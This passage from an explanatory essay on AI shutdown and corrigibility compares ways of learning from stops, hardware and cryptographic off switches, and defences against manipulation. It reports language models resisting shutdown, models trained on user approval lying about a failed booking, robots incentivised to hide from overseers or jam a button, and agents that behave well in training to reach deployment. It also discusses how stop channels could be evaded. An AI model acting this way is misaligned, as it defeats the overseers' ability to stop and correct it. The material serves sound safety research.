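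For an off switch, the options are to press it or to do nothing. Neither has a reward of its own, so the robot translates each into something it could do. Pressing the switch corresponds to what the robot has done so far, followed by staying still. Doing nothing corresponds to the robot completing its plan. If *r* is a candidate reward function, the probability of a press is

P(off | *r*) = exp(β *r*(stopped)) / [exp(β *r*(stopped)) + exp(β *r*(completed))].

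Here a higher β means a more rational person, the reverse of its meaning in the off-switch game. If stopping is worth 0, a bad plan is worth −10 and a good plan is worth 13.4, then a β of 0.22 gives the supervisor's rates of 90% and 5%. After a press, the robot multiplies the prior probability of each candidate *r* by the formula's value for that *r*, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

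The update applies to reward functions, so it affects plans that the supervisor has never seen. If she stops the robot as it swings a load over a colleague, reward functions that ignore people become less probable, and the robot has a reason to keep loads away from people in all the other aisles.

Jeon and colleagues add that the overseer's choice of the off switch is also evidence. She could have nudged the robot or told it what to do, so turning it off suggests that stopping was the more suitable response. The timing of an intervention can also be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), which examined physical corrections to a robot's movement, reports that timing improved early guesses about the person's goal but did little to refine detailed constraints on the task.

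All this requires a grade-four model, and errors in that model can mislead the robot. The formula assumes that the supervisor compared stopping with what the robot was going to do. If she wrongly thinks the robot is about to reverse into a rack, she may stop it when it was planning to drive forward, and it will conclude that she dislikes driving forward. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a mistaken model of the human could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

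### Learning to drive from 1,926 stops

A robot can also learn from being stopped without inferring any reward function. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) built a small wheeled robot that learned to follow sidewalks from a record of when people had taken it out of autonomous mode.

The robot had a front camera and controlled its own steering. A person followed nearby with a remote control and took over when the robot hit an obstacle, entered the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. The person then put the robot back on the sidewalk and switched autonomy on again. Over 6 hours and 17.4 km, the researchers recorded the camera image, the steering command and whether autonomy was on every half metre. The person took over 1,926 times, about once every nine metres.

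They trained a neural network to take the current image and a sequence of future steering commands, and to predict the probability of a takeover at each step. Because takeovers were rare in the data, they made sure that half the training examples ended in one. When driving, the robot considered many command sequences, chose the one with the lowest total predicted probability of a takeover, carried out the first command and planned again. They gave the robot no reward function and no definition of a sidewalk.

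On 2.3 km of sidewalk that was not in the training data, the LaND robot averaged 87.5 metres between takeovers. A robot trained to imitate good driving averaged 13.4 metres. A reinforcement learner that lost a point for each takeover averaged 2.0 metres, so performance depended on how the robot used the takeover signal as well as on having it. About a third of the LaND robot's runs exceeded 50 metres, and no run with the other two methods did. Kahn and colleagues note that they couldn't reproduce the earlier methods exactly.

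In a further test on 1.3 km of new sidewalk, the robot averaged 101.2 metres. After training on data from that test, it averaged 218.3 metres on the same stretch. The robot had learned from its latest mistakes, but the test didn't measure how well the improvement would carry over to other streets.

This is strong evidence that a robot can learn a task from a record of stops. But the network is a grade-three forecast of what a person will do in response to the robot's actions, and the robot uses it to make stops less likely. On the sidewalk, the robot controlled only its steering and a person followed close behind, so the practical way to avoid stops was to drive well. A robot that could outrun the person or hide could also avoid stops that way.

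### Penalising the stop

A simpler method omits the forecast and penalizes whatever the robot did just before a stop. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the learner −1 for the step before a human intervenes and 0 for every other step. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then looks for the policy that leads to the fewest interventions. The method doesn't require the human's own actions to be good. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows that the car shouldn't have got into that position, even though her braking isn't an example of good driving.

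The method assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the robot acts badly. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors, some of which intervened mainly when the robot's action was clearly worse than their own, and others at random. On a scale where a good reference policy scores 100, the method averaged 78 for turning a pen in a robotic hand and 104 for a walking task with the first kind of supervisor, compared with 35 and 67 with the random kind. With a person supervising a real robot arm, the method learned within 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

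Given the warehouse supervisor's habits, such a learner would lose 0.9 on average for a bad plan and 0.05 for a good one, so it would come to prefer good plans without representing her reasons or even her existence. Problems arise when some plans take the robot behind the tall racking, where she can't see it.

| Plan | Chance that she stops it | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| Good, in view | 0.05 | −0.05 |
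| Bad, in view | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Bad, behind the racking | 0 | 0 |

A learner penalized for being stopped has a reason to avoid stops. It prefers a bad plan the overseer can't see to a good plan she can, and it would rather disable the button than carry out either plan in her view. Lost reward had a similar effect on the robot that sorted boxes indoors because people stopped it in the rain. A robot that uses stops as evidence, as in the off-switch game, has no such reason to hide.

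The method needs no overseer model, but its learned values amount to a discounted count of expected future stops. A strict ban on human models might therefore exclude both this method and the sidewalk robot's forecast.

The label may also put the penalty on the wrong step. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs. The robot's latest action was about as good when people stepped in as when they didn't, but before interventions the robot had made little or no progress over a longer period. A penalty on the final step would often fall on a reasonable action at the end of a slow stretch, although a learner that traces consequences backwards may spread some of the penalty to earlier steps.

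Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the learner a bonus for the actions people take when they intervene, which encourages it to explore similar ones. But a learner that passed the value of this bonus back to earlier steps would come to favour the mistakes that led people to intervene. To prevent this, they keep two sets of value estimates. The estimates that include the bonus guide the robot's choices, but only those based on the original task reward pass value back to earlier steps. Penalties can thus encourage a learner to prevent a stop, while bonuses can encourage it to cause one, though this way of assigning credit at least partly remedies the second problem.

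### Leaving correction to engineers

Designers can avoid both incentives by letting the robot learn nothing from a stop and having engineers correct it between runs. The engineers read the log, work out what went wrong and change the reward function, the code or the training data, so the robot itself doesn't need to understand people. They can also ask the supervisor why she pressed the button, and one sentence from her may tell them what the robot would have to infer from many presses.

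A robot that can be corrected must accept changes to its goals as well as interruptions. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016) distinguishes indifference to changes in an agent's goals from safe interruptibility, which concerns interventions in what the agent does. A robot that is only safely interruptible might stop every day without resisting and still have a reason to prevent engineers from changing its reward function.

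The main drawback of repairing learned components is the time it takes. Kahn and colleagues describe the work as slow, expensive and largely trial and error, since it can involve redesigning networks, tuning settings, and collecting and labelling more data. If an engineer had spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 1,926 takeovers in their six hours of driving, the review would have taken 321 hours. Engineers would presumably group similar failures, but they would still have to diagnose each group.

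Less frequent updates also make it harder for the supervisor to see what her interventions have achieved. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that when a robot learns in batches, people may not be able to tell which correction changed its behaviour. If it learns from each correction immediately, they can see how it interpreted that correction and notice if it misunderstood. Engineers can partly compensate by testing a new version before releasing it.

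In the meantime, something has to keep the robot from restarting the bad plan 100 times. A simple rule would hold any stopped plan until a person releases it. The robot needs only grade two to follow this rule. A bad plan would then have a one in ten chance of finishing, whereas without the rule it would finish about ten times in 100 attempts. If the robot starts 100 different plans in a day, the supervisor will stop about 22, of which 18 are bad and 4 are good.

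The rule has two weaknesses. It covers the stopped plan but not the reason it was stopped, so a robot that still counts only crates may choose the nearest variant, such as swinging the same load over the next aisle. A hold also uses up working time, which gives the robot a motive to avoid the button unless indifference or a similar design removes that motive.

### When a stop is not a verdict

People also stop machines that are doing nothing wrong. The supervisor may need the aisle for a delivery or the charger for another robot. In the rain example, the weather was the reason for the stop, and carrying boxes was still the right job.

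Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a company's summary of research by Anthropic, gives some reasons people interrupt the coding agent Claude Code. In 32% of interruptions they wanted to supply missing technical context, in 17% the agent seemed stuck or slow, and in 7% they had received enough help to continue on their own. An agent that treated the last kind of interruption as criticism would learn not to give useful help quickly.

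If the supervisor sometimes stops the robot for reasons unrelated to its plan, a stop is weaker evidence that the plan was bad, even for a robot that models her correctly. Suppose there is also a 20% chance, whatever the plan, that she stops the robot because she needs its space for something else. She now stops 92% of bad plans and 24% of good ones, so the probability that a stopped plan was good is 0.51 instead of 0.18. A robot that doesn't know about the extra stops will still estimate about 0.18 and abandon plans that are slightly more likely to be good than bad.

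Separate "pause" and "reject" buttons would distinguish the cases without the robot having to work out the supervisor's reasons. It would resume the same plan after "pause", as an indifferent or safely interruptible robot would anyway, and hold the plan for review after "reject". But in an emergency a person may hit whichever button is nearer, so "reject" is the safer meaning for any stop she hasn't labelled. If she never used "pause", the robot would hold about 19 good plans in every 100 it started, compared with 4 when she stopped it only for its mistakes. Most of those holds would be short, because a supervisor who only wanted the aisle could release the plan herself.

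## Physical stop signals and authenticated channels

With separate "pause" and "reject" buttons, the robot responds to an event and doesn't have to work out what the supervisor wants. A designer can define shutdown the same way, so that the robot stops when a circuit opens or when a message with a valid digital signature arrives, regardless of what anyone wants at that moment. A robot at grade two can follow such a rule.

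In Holtman's simulated factory agent, a button sensor determines which rewards apply. He assumes the agent's sensors work, although he notes that real ones can fail or be fooled.

A robot that must halt when a valid stop message reaches its radio can unplug its aerial without breaking the rule, because no message then arrives. A rule to halt when the supervisor sends a stop message would still apply with the aerial unplugged, but the robot would have to represent something the supervisor does. Carey and Everitt treat the request and the shutdown as separate events, and their definition of obedience requires the agent to ensure that the request leads to the shutdown. A designer who prefers the first rule must protect the aerial some other way, for example by sealing it in a case or making the agent indifferent to whether the message arrives.

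### From the supervisor to the motors

Stopping a robot takes several steps, any of which can fail. Someone notices a problem, decides to act, and presses a button or signs a message. The signal travels to the robot, the robot's hardware or software recognises it, and the motors stop.

The person who sees the danger may not have the authority to order a stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of United States workplace inspectors, who cannot close a plant when they find an imminent danger. Instead, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a district court for an order. Someone who does have the authority may be asleep, mistaken, or influenced by another person or by the robot.

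The next risk is forgery. Anyone who can reach an unguarded button can press it, and anyone who can send the robot messages can claim to be its supervisor. Public-key cryptography addresses false claims of being the supervisor. The supervisor signs each order with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key can't produce signatures, so even someone who copied the robot's entire memory couldn't forge an order. An attacker could still record a genuine order and send it again later. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design for AI chips that prevents this by having the receiver issue a new random number each time, which the signature must cover.

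A genuine signal can also fail to arrive because a cable breaks or somebody jams the radio. A robot designed to run until it receives a stop signal will then keep running. Even if the signal arrives, software may still have to recognise it and act on it.

### Stops that need no cooperation

A switch that cuts the current to a robot's motors stops them regardless of what the software is doing. A command works only if the software receives it and carries it out, and a capable agent might change that software. The robot dog in Palisade Research's experiment could resist shutdown because its button only triggered code. If the button had disconnected the battery, editing the code wouldn't have kept the dog walking.

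According to *The Law of Stop*, an automatic shutdown system in an industrial plant closes valves to bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Most of these systems do the same when they lose power or signal, although the technical standard doesn't require it. Engineers also have to plan the order in which things stop. For example, a warehouse robot holding a load overhead shouldn't go limp, so its brakes might use springs that clamp shut when the current fails.

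Holtman thinks it is easy to provide a physical off switch for limited machines such as self-driving cars. Designers only have to ensure that nothing the car controls can damage the switch or keep people away from it. This becomes hard for a general agent that can build new equipment or take control of existing equipment, which he thinks includes any sufficiently advanced agent with an Internet connection. Cutting the power in one building would also not stop copies running in another.

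For AI chips, Petrie proposes a dead man's switch, which stops a chip that hasn't recently received permission to run. His reason is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, which would work as follows:

1. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
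2. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises use of the chip.
3. If it receives a licence correctly signed for that number, it increases its allowance.
4. Each operation it authorises reduces the allowance, and at zero it halts the part of the chip it controls.

Petrie calculates that 10,000 such blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes similar licences as temporary passwords for a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, suggest tokens that expire quickly, so that their issuer could shut down every system that depends on them by halting the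 supply. They compare this to dangerous bacteria bred to need a rare chemical not found outside the laboratory.

A stop of this kind takes effect only when the current permission runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't disable the chips, but this also means an unlicensed chip could keep running for days.

A warehouse robot needs a much shorter limit. Suppose it receives a signed "carry on" message every second, and the radio loses 1% of these messages at random. If the robot halts after one missing message, it will halt needlessly about 36 times an hour. If it waits for three missing messages in a row, it will halt needlessly about once every 12 days of operation, but a real stop may take up to three seconds. Radio failures often come in bursts, so needless stops would probably be more frequent in practice.

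### Lost, stolen and coerced keys

The consequences of losing control of a key depend on whether a signature orders a stop or permits the robot to run.

| What goes wrong | A signature orders a stop | A signature permits running |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody blocks the message or keeps the key holder from signing | The robot keeps running | The robot stops when its permission expires |
| Somebody destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can order a stop | The robot stops and nobody can restart it |
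| Somebody steals the key or forces its holder to sign | The robot stops when it shouldn't | The robot keeps running when it should stop |

A robot that wants to keep working has a reason to steal the key or pressure the key holder under a permission scheme, and to destroy the key or block the message under a stop-order scheme. Better cryptography can't prevent coercion, because a signature made under threat is mathematically identical to one made freely.

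Petrie recommends guarding against theft with secure hardware for storing keys, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must sign together. Requiring several signatures would also make coercion harder, but it could seriously delay a stop order. Suppose there are three key holders, and the chance of reaching each within a minute is 0.9. If any one of them can order a stop, the chance that the order goes out within the minute is 0.999. The chance falls to 0.972 if two must sign and to 0.729 if all three must.

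A needless stop usually does less harm than a missed one, so a designer might let any one key stop the robot but require two to restart it. One coerced key holder could then interrupt the work but not restart the robot.

### Were the instructions clear?

Developers usually stop language-model agents with a written request, so the model has to cooperate unless something outside it ends the process. Schlatter and colleagues gave models from 2025 a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable of the thirteen models usually found a way to carry on. Telling them to allow the shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in two of the three, but Grok 4 still resisted in most runs.

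In Google DeepMind's reply, Rajamanoharan and Nanda blamed unclear instructions. They revised the prompt to give shutdown priority and to explain that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. All three models they tested then complied every time, even when told they would be wiped and replaced. The researchers don't claim that this prompt would work everywhere. They conclude that the models' behaviour depends too heavily on the wording for this experiment to provide much evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

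A commenter on their post objected that the models might have reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, but given more weight to an explicit order. The commenter expects this reasoning to strengthen as developers train models on longer tasks. Both explanations are consistent with the results, and in both the models kept running to finish the maths problems. But a clear instruction may not be enough if the model doubts who sent it.

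### Signed requests to language models

Biyani and colleagues gave models a way to check requests to stop. Their method, ShutdownMod, cuts off the record of an agent's work on a task, inserts a request to stop and asks a model to respond. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sets: SWE-bench Verified (software problems to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with a coding agent). They planned 63,000 tests, using seven models, six kinds of request and ten positions in each record.

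The six requests were a plain "stop now", an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, a production failure, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning about the token budget. A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for a signature check. The instructions identified the trusted operator's key in advance, and a controller outside the model checked the signature. The check was optional, and a model that stopped without it counted as compliant.

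Across all seven models, 0.8% of replies in the SWE-bench tests were non-compliant, compared with 1.4% for SWE-chat and 3.6% for Terminal-Bench. These figures leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, such as empty or badly formatted ones, which made up another 2.4%, 1.9% and 6.0%.

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the same requests on the first two sets without a trusted operator, a signature or a way to check. They also hid the overseer's emergency halt in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, where the correct response was to ignore it. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results.

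| Model | Non-compliance, no check | Non-compliance, check offered | Clear stops, no check | Clear stops, check offered | Planted requests obeyed, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 52.5% | 73.9% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 70.9% | 94.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 93.9% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 92.7% | 99.4% | 15 of 32 |
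| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 93.3% | 71.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 96.0% | 98.8% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 12 of 32 |

When the models had no way to check whether a stop request was genuine, those that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to obey planted ones. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests, while Qwen ignored all of them but also failed to stop for almost half of the genuine ones. DeepSeek was the only model that did fairly well on both.

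Non-compliance fell for six of the seven models when they could check. The columns for clear stops give a fairer comparison, because the earlier runs counted a silent reply as non-compliance and the later ones did not. Fable 5's clear stops rose from 77.0% to 93.9%, a smaller change than its fall in non-compliance from 23.0% to zero. DeepSeek's non-compliance rose only slightly, but its clear stops fell by a large amount. Some of that drop may be due to formatting errors.

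### What the comparison leaves uncertain

The improvement may not be due to signatures. The earlier runs placed each request at one random position per task, whereas the later ones used ten. The later requests also came with a reminder that they were signed orders from the operator, which may have persuaded some models to comply without checking the signature. Kimi's non-compliance fell by 25 percentage points, although it received a confirmed signature in only 27% of its responses. Kimi might also have obeyed a planted request that falsely claimed to be signed.

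Biyani and colleagues didn't test this. Every signature check that the controller accepted on the two benchmarks confirmed the request as genuine, and the researchers planted requests only in runs without a check. Sending the same request with valid, invalid and missing signatures would better measure what the signature contributes. A signature doesn't protect against forgery if the receiver obeys without checking it, and GPT-5.6-Sol stopped almost every time on Terminal-Bench even though it received confirmation in only 6.9% of its responses.

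The models were also responding to recorded histories. The researchers blocked any further task commands, and a model's decision to stop didn't end a running process. Each test began after the request had arrived, so an agent that would have prevented its operator from sending one could still get a perfect score. Language models acting as outside judges found the benchmark transcripts much easier to recognise as tests than those from SWE-chat, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

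### Refusing a verified order

Some models continued even after the controller had confirmed the signature. These cases made up 25.1% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified, 11.4% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 60.8% on SWE-chat. They were rare, at roughly 0.3%, 0.9% and 1.1%, respectively, of all responses in which the model received confirmation. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

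Not all of these responses show resistance. On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses with a labelled reason accepted the order in words but chose the command to postpone it. Other models misread the order's purpose. When Kimi was warned that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. A signature can't correct that kind of mistake, because the mistake doesn't come from doubt about the message or its sender.

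On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for continuing was doubt that the stop signal was authentic, at 38.6%. Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few used the check that could have resolved the doubt. Another 22.0% prioritized the task. A separate model assigned these labels from what the agents wrote, so they don't establish why the agents continued.

### Why the system should care

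A successful signature check establishes that somebody with the right key signed the message. If the key is secure, this settles who sent it, but not whether that person was acting freely and was well informed. It also doesn't give the system a reason to stop. If the crate-maximising robot receives a validly signed stop order halfway through its shift, stopping leaves it with 50 crates and continuing gives it 100. The public key would even help the robot avoid shutdown, because the robot could use it to identify which messages to block.

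Authentication is more useful to a robot that has a reason to defer. In the pallet example from the off-switch game, waiting for a rational supervisor was worth 6 and acting at once was worth 2. Suppose a prankster forges stop orders against 80% of the robot's proposals, good and bad alike. If the robot obeys every order, waiting is worth only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so it should act at once. If it can discard the forgeries, waiting is worth 6 again. An indifferent or neutral robot doesn't treat an order as evidence, but a signature still limits who can stop it.

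The controller in ShutdownMod only checked signatures, but in a deployed system it could also end the process as soon as it received a valid order, without asking the model to agree. The order would then work more like a power cut than a request. The model's motives would still matter before the order arrived, because the model might disable the controller or start a copy of itself somewhere the controller couldn't reach.

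## Avoiding manipulation without representing the overseer

A signed stop order is no help if the robot has influenced the supervisor never to send one. Kumar and Garrabrant expected that a system with no model of people would find it harder to manipulate them. This is plausible for manipulation that the system plans, but a system can also learn to manipulate people by trial and error. Two methods meant to remove a system's motive to influence people also work only if somebody has marked which parts of the world are off limits.

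### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. A robot could manipulate its supervisor in all three ways. It could play a sound that calms her without her noticing, hide a damaged pallet from her, or set off an alarm whenever she reached for the button until she gave up.

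Many accounts of manipulation assume that the manipulator intends to influence somebody, an assumption that is hard to apply to a machine. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if it reasons or plans about how the influence will serve its objective. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on its incentive, and one with random settings could manipulate somebody by chance.

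The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation comes closest to covering a machine that doesn't plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account says that a manipulator influences someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons for her to do what he wants. A robot with no concept of reasons can't take them into account, although whoever designed its reward seems responsible for any negligence. In this section, manipulation means changing a person's beliefs, wants or choices by a method that works whether or not it gives her a good reason to change.

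Knowing how to influence a person is different from having an incentive to do it. A robot might have read every psychology textbook but gain nothing by using that knowledge. The crate-maximising robot would gain by calming its supervisor, but might not know how. If it tries things at random and repeats whatever leads to more crates, it may end up calming her anyway. This blind optimisation requires an incentive but no knowledge of people.

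### Telling a helpful model from a manipulative one

*Thoughts on Human Models* warns that modelling people is close to manipulating them. This could mean that a system that models people is likely to start manipulating them, or that engineers would struggle to tell the two apart. The second seems the stronger reason for a ban on modelling people. If a robot is supposed to model only shelves and loads, an engineer who finds it predicting the supervisor's reactions knows that something is wrong. The engineer learns little from this if the robot's job is to give the supervisor what she wants, because serving her and manipulating her both involve predicting her reactions.

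However, a ban on human models also limits how people can oversee a system's reasoning. Feedback on a system's results can be largely independent of people, as when a sensor counts crates, but feedback on its reasoning reflects how people think, so a system trained on it will learn something about them. A strict ban would rule out this feedback, costing designers a chance to correct a system that gets good results by a dangerous method. They could still read its reasoning without training on their judgments, but rejecting versions that looked wrong would add to the slow outside selection that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

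How much human feedback on a system's reasoning teaches it about people depends on the task. A system that sells things must already know so much about people that the feedback would add little, but a system that solves physics problems might otherwise learn almost nothing about them. The trade-off is therefore hardest in technical work, where a ban on modeling people is most practical but the feedback would do most to undermine it.

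### A learner that records only clicks

Suppose a news app can show item A or item B in each round. Users click A 50% of the time. They click B 40% of the time at first, but each showing of B raises that rate by one percentage point, up to 80%.

Over 1,000 rounds, always showing A gets 500 clicks on average. Always showing B gets 23.8 clicks in the first 40 rounds (0.40 + 0.41 + … + 0.79) and 768 in the rest (960 × 0.80), or about 792 in total.

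A learner that keeps only an average click rate for each item, with no representation of users or their tastes, can discover this. B's average over its first *n* showings is 0.40 + 0.005(*n* − 1) while its rate is still rising, so it overtakes A's after 21 showings. A learner that tried each item ten times would typically measure 44.5% for B and stay with A. One that tried each item 40 times would measure 59.5%, switch to B, and keep pushing users' tastes towards B.

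A short horizon doesn't reliably prevent this, because the learner's averages mix clicks from before and after it changed people's tastes, much like the Q-learning records that misled Krueger and colleagues' agent. By contrast, a planner that had the current click rates and optimized only for the next click would always show A.

We can't tell from clicks alone whether B has done any harm. Users may have learned to enjoy string quartets or picked up a habit they regret, and the learner would show B in either case.

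The same arithmetic applies to a stop button. Suppose the robot earns a point for each run that nobody stops. The supervisor stops half the runs on its usual route because she needs the aisle. She at first stops 60% of the runs on a second route, which passes close to people, but she gets slightly more used to it with each run she watches and eventually stops only 20%. A robot that repeats whatever earns more points will settle on the second route. By then it will have reduced the supervisor's vigilance, which Carey and Everitt's results on utility indifference depend on. It can do this at grade one, with no representation of the supervisor or even of the button.

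### Training on users' approval

Experiments with language models show what training on approval can produce, although these models already know a great deal about people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations and trained the model to favour the kind that users liked.

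In one setting, the model tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to mark the model down if it mentioned the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged it. The model learned to encourage these users within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice.

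The safeguards had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little to prevent the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the booking setting, using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the trained model from lying about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of making one instead. The trained models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change. The harmful behavior emerged even though the conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short horizon did not prevent it.

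The experiment used no real users and can't establish what a system without human models would do, but it suggests that such a system would lack the information needed to target particular people. The model could single out 2% of users because their messages and background descriptions contained cues about them. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Withholding information about the overseer should therefore make her particular weaknesses harder to exploit, but would still allow a trick that works on almost everyone, such as reporting every job as finished.

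### Lonely causal decision theory

A planner poses a different problem from a trial-and-error learner, because it can work out in advance how to influence somebody. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a planner that ignores this kind of influence. LCDT stands for lonely causal decision theory. An ordinary causal planner traces the effects of each possible action and picks the action with the best results. An LCDT planner changes its causal model first:

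1. It starts with a model that labels every decision made by an agent, including its own later decisions.
2. It follows each path from its present decision to another labelled decision and cuts the last link.
3. It gives each of those decisions a fixed probability distribution, based on what it expected before choosing an action.
4. It finds the best action in the altered model and carries it out in the real world.

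The cuts apply only while it is choosing, so it can still learn accurately how people react to it.

Suppose the robot's shift is worth 10 if it finishes and 0 if the supervisor presses the button, which she will do with probability 0.5. The robot can show a green light that makes her think all is well and lowers the probability to 0.1. It can also jam the button. Each action subtracts 1 from the robot's payoff.

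| Robot's choice | Value in the full model | Value after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 5 |
| Show the green light | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
| Jam the button | 10 − 1 = 9 | 9 |

After the cuts, the robot plans as if the light can't affect her decision, so it has no reason to show the light. The fixed probability doesn't have to be accurate, because the robot loses 1 and gains nothing by showing the light, whatever the probability is.

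The robot still has an incentive to jam the button if it expects to go on working. The jam acts between the supervisor's decision and the motors, so its effect doesn't pass through her decision, and LCDT doesn't remove that effect. A designer would need utility indifference or something similar to deal with the jam.

LCDT could also make a badly motivated agent easier to catch. In one of the proposal's test problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in training or already deployed. Misbehaving in training earns 1, but the overseer then stops the agent. Misbehaving after deployment earns 4. An agent that always misbehaves earns 1, while one that misbehaves half the time averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.5. An ordinary planner therefore has a reason to behave well some of the time, so that it might reach deployment. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer, so it has no reason to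 behave well in training. It always misbehaves, and the overseer can catch it before deployment.

### What the cuts cost

An LCDT agent can't usefully ask a person to open a door, because it calculates that asking won't change what she does. If its reward depends on a person's approval, every action looks equally good to it. A commenter on the proposal points out that the agent could work much better with a reward from a sensor, while still having less incentive to deceive bystanders. Even then, the agent would calculate no benefit from telling an engineer that its shutdown button was broken, a report that Soares and colleagues require of a corrigible agent.

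*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests using LCDT agents mainly to imitate people, because an imitator has to predict people but doesn't have to influence them. This may be a good use for LCDT, but it requires a detailed human model, so it would violate a ban on modeling people.

By the proposal's own account, its guarantees also disappear if the labels are missing. If the agent models a person as a collection of mechanical parts, none of which counts as an agent, it finds no decision to cut off and may deceive her. A robot banned from modeling humans could be in this position. At grade three, the supervisor may appear in its world model only as a change in how often the button goes down after a green light. That change isn't labeled as anyone's decision, so showing the light is worth 8 again.

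A system might learn to recognise agents by itself. Language models, for example, may need the concept to predict text about people. Developers could also train the system to copy the human habit of treating things as agents, since people see too many agents rather than too few. Either way, the system has to learn about people or from them. Training for results may also favour world models that avoid labelling people as agents, because a system that doesn't recognise somebody as an agent has more ways to achieve its goals.

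### Removing a path from the objective

Designers can instead choose what to protect. Three years before the work on MONA, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed rewarding an agent only for effects that follow permitted causal paths. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect an agent's decisions, the things they affect and its reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, show how to read from such a diagram what an agent could have an incentive to observe or control. A simple diagram for the news app looks like this:

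```
item shown ------> clicks ------> reward
     |                ^
     v                |
users' tastes --------+
```

An agent has a control incentive over something if it could change its reward by changing that thing. The diagram allows this incentive over users' tastes because arrows lead from the item to tastes and from tastes to the reward.

The designers mark tastes as delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what they should be and deliberately influencing them could easily do harm. They score each action *a* as if tastes had developed under some default behaviour. If *Z* stands for tastes and *U* for total reward, the agent maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*_default) instead of *U*(*a*, *Z*_a). The scoring therefore omits the arrow from the item to tastes, although the item still affects tastes in the world.

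Suppose the default is always to show A. Users' interest in B stays at 40% in the scoring, so always showing A scores 500, always showing B scores 400, and the agent shows A. But if the default is to alternate, interest in B in the scoring rises to 80% over the first 80 rounds, whatever the agent does. Always showing B now scores about 784, and B soon becomes the better choice in each round. The agent no longer has an incentive to shape tastes, but it will still shape them faster than the default would have.

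So designers need to think about people when they choose the default. The simplest option is to hold the delicate variable at its present value, which requires measuring it but not forecasting it. That would be the easiest choice to defend under a ban on human models.

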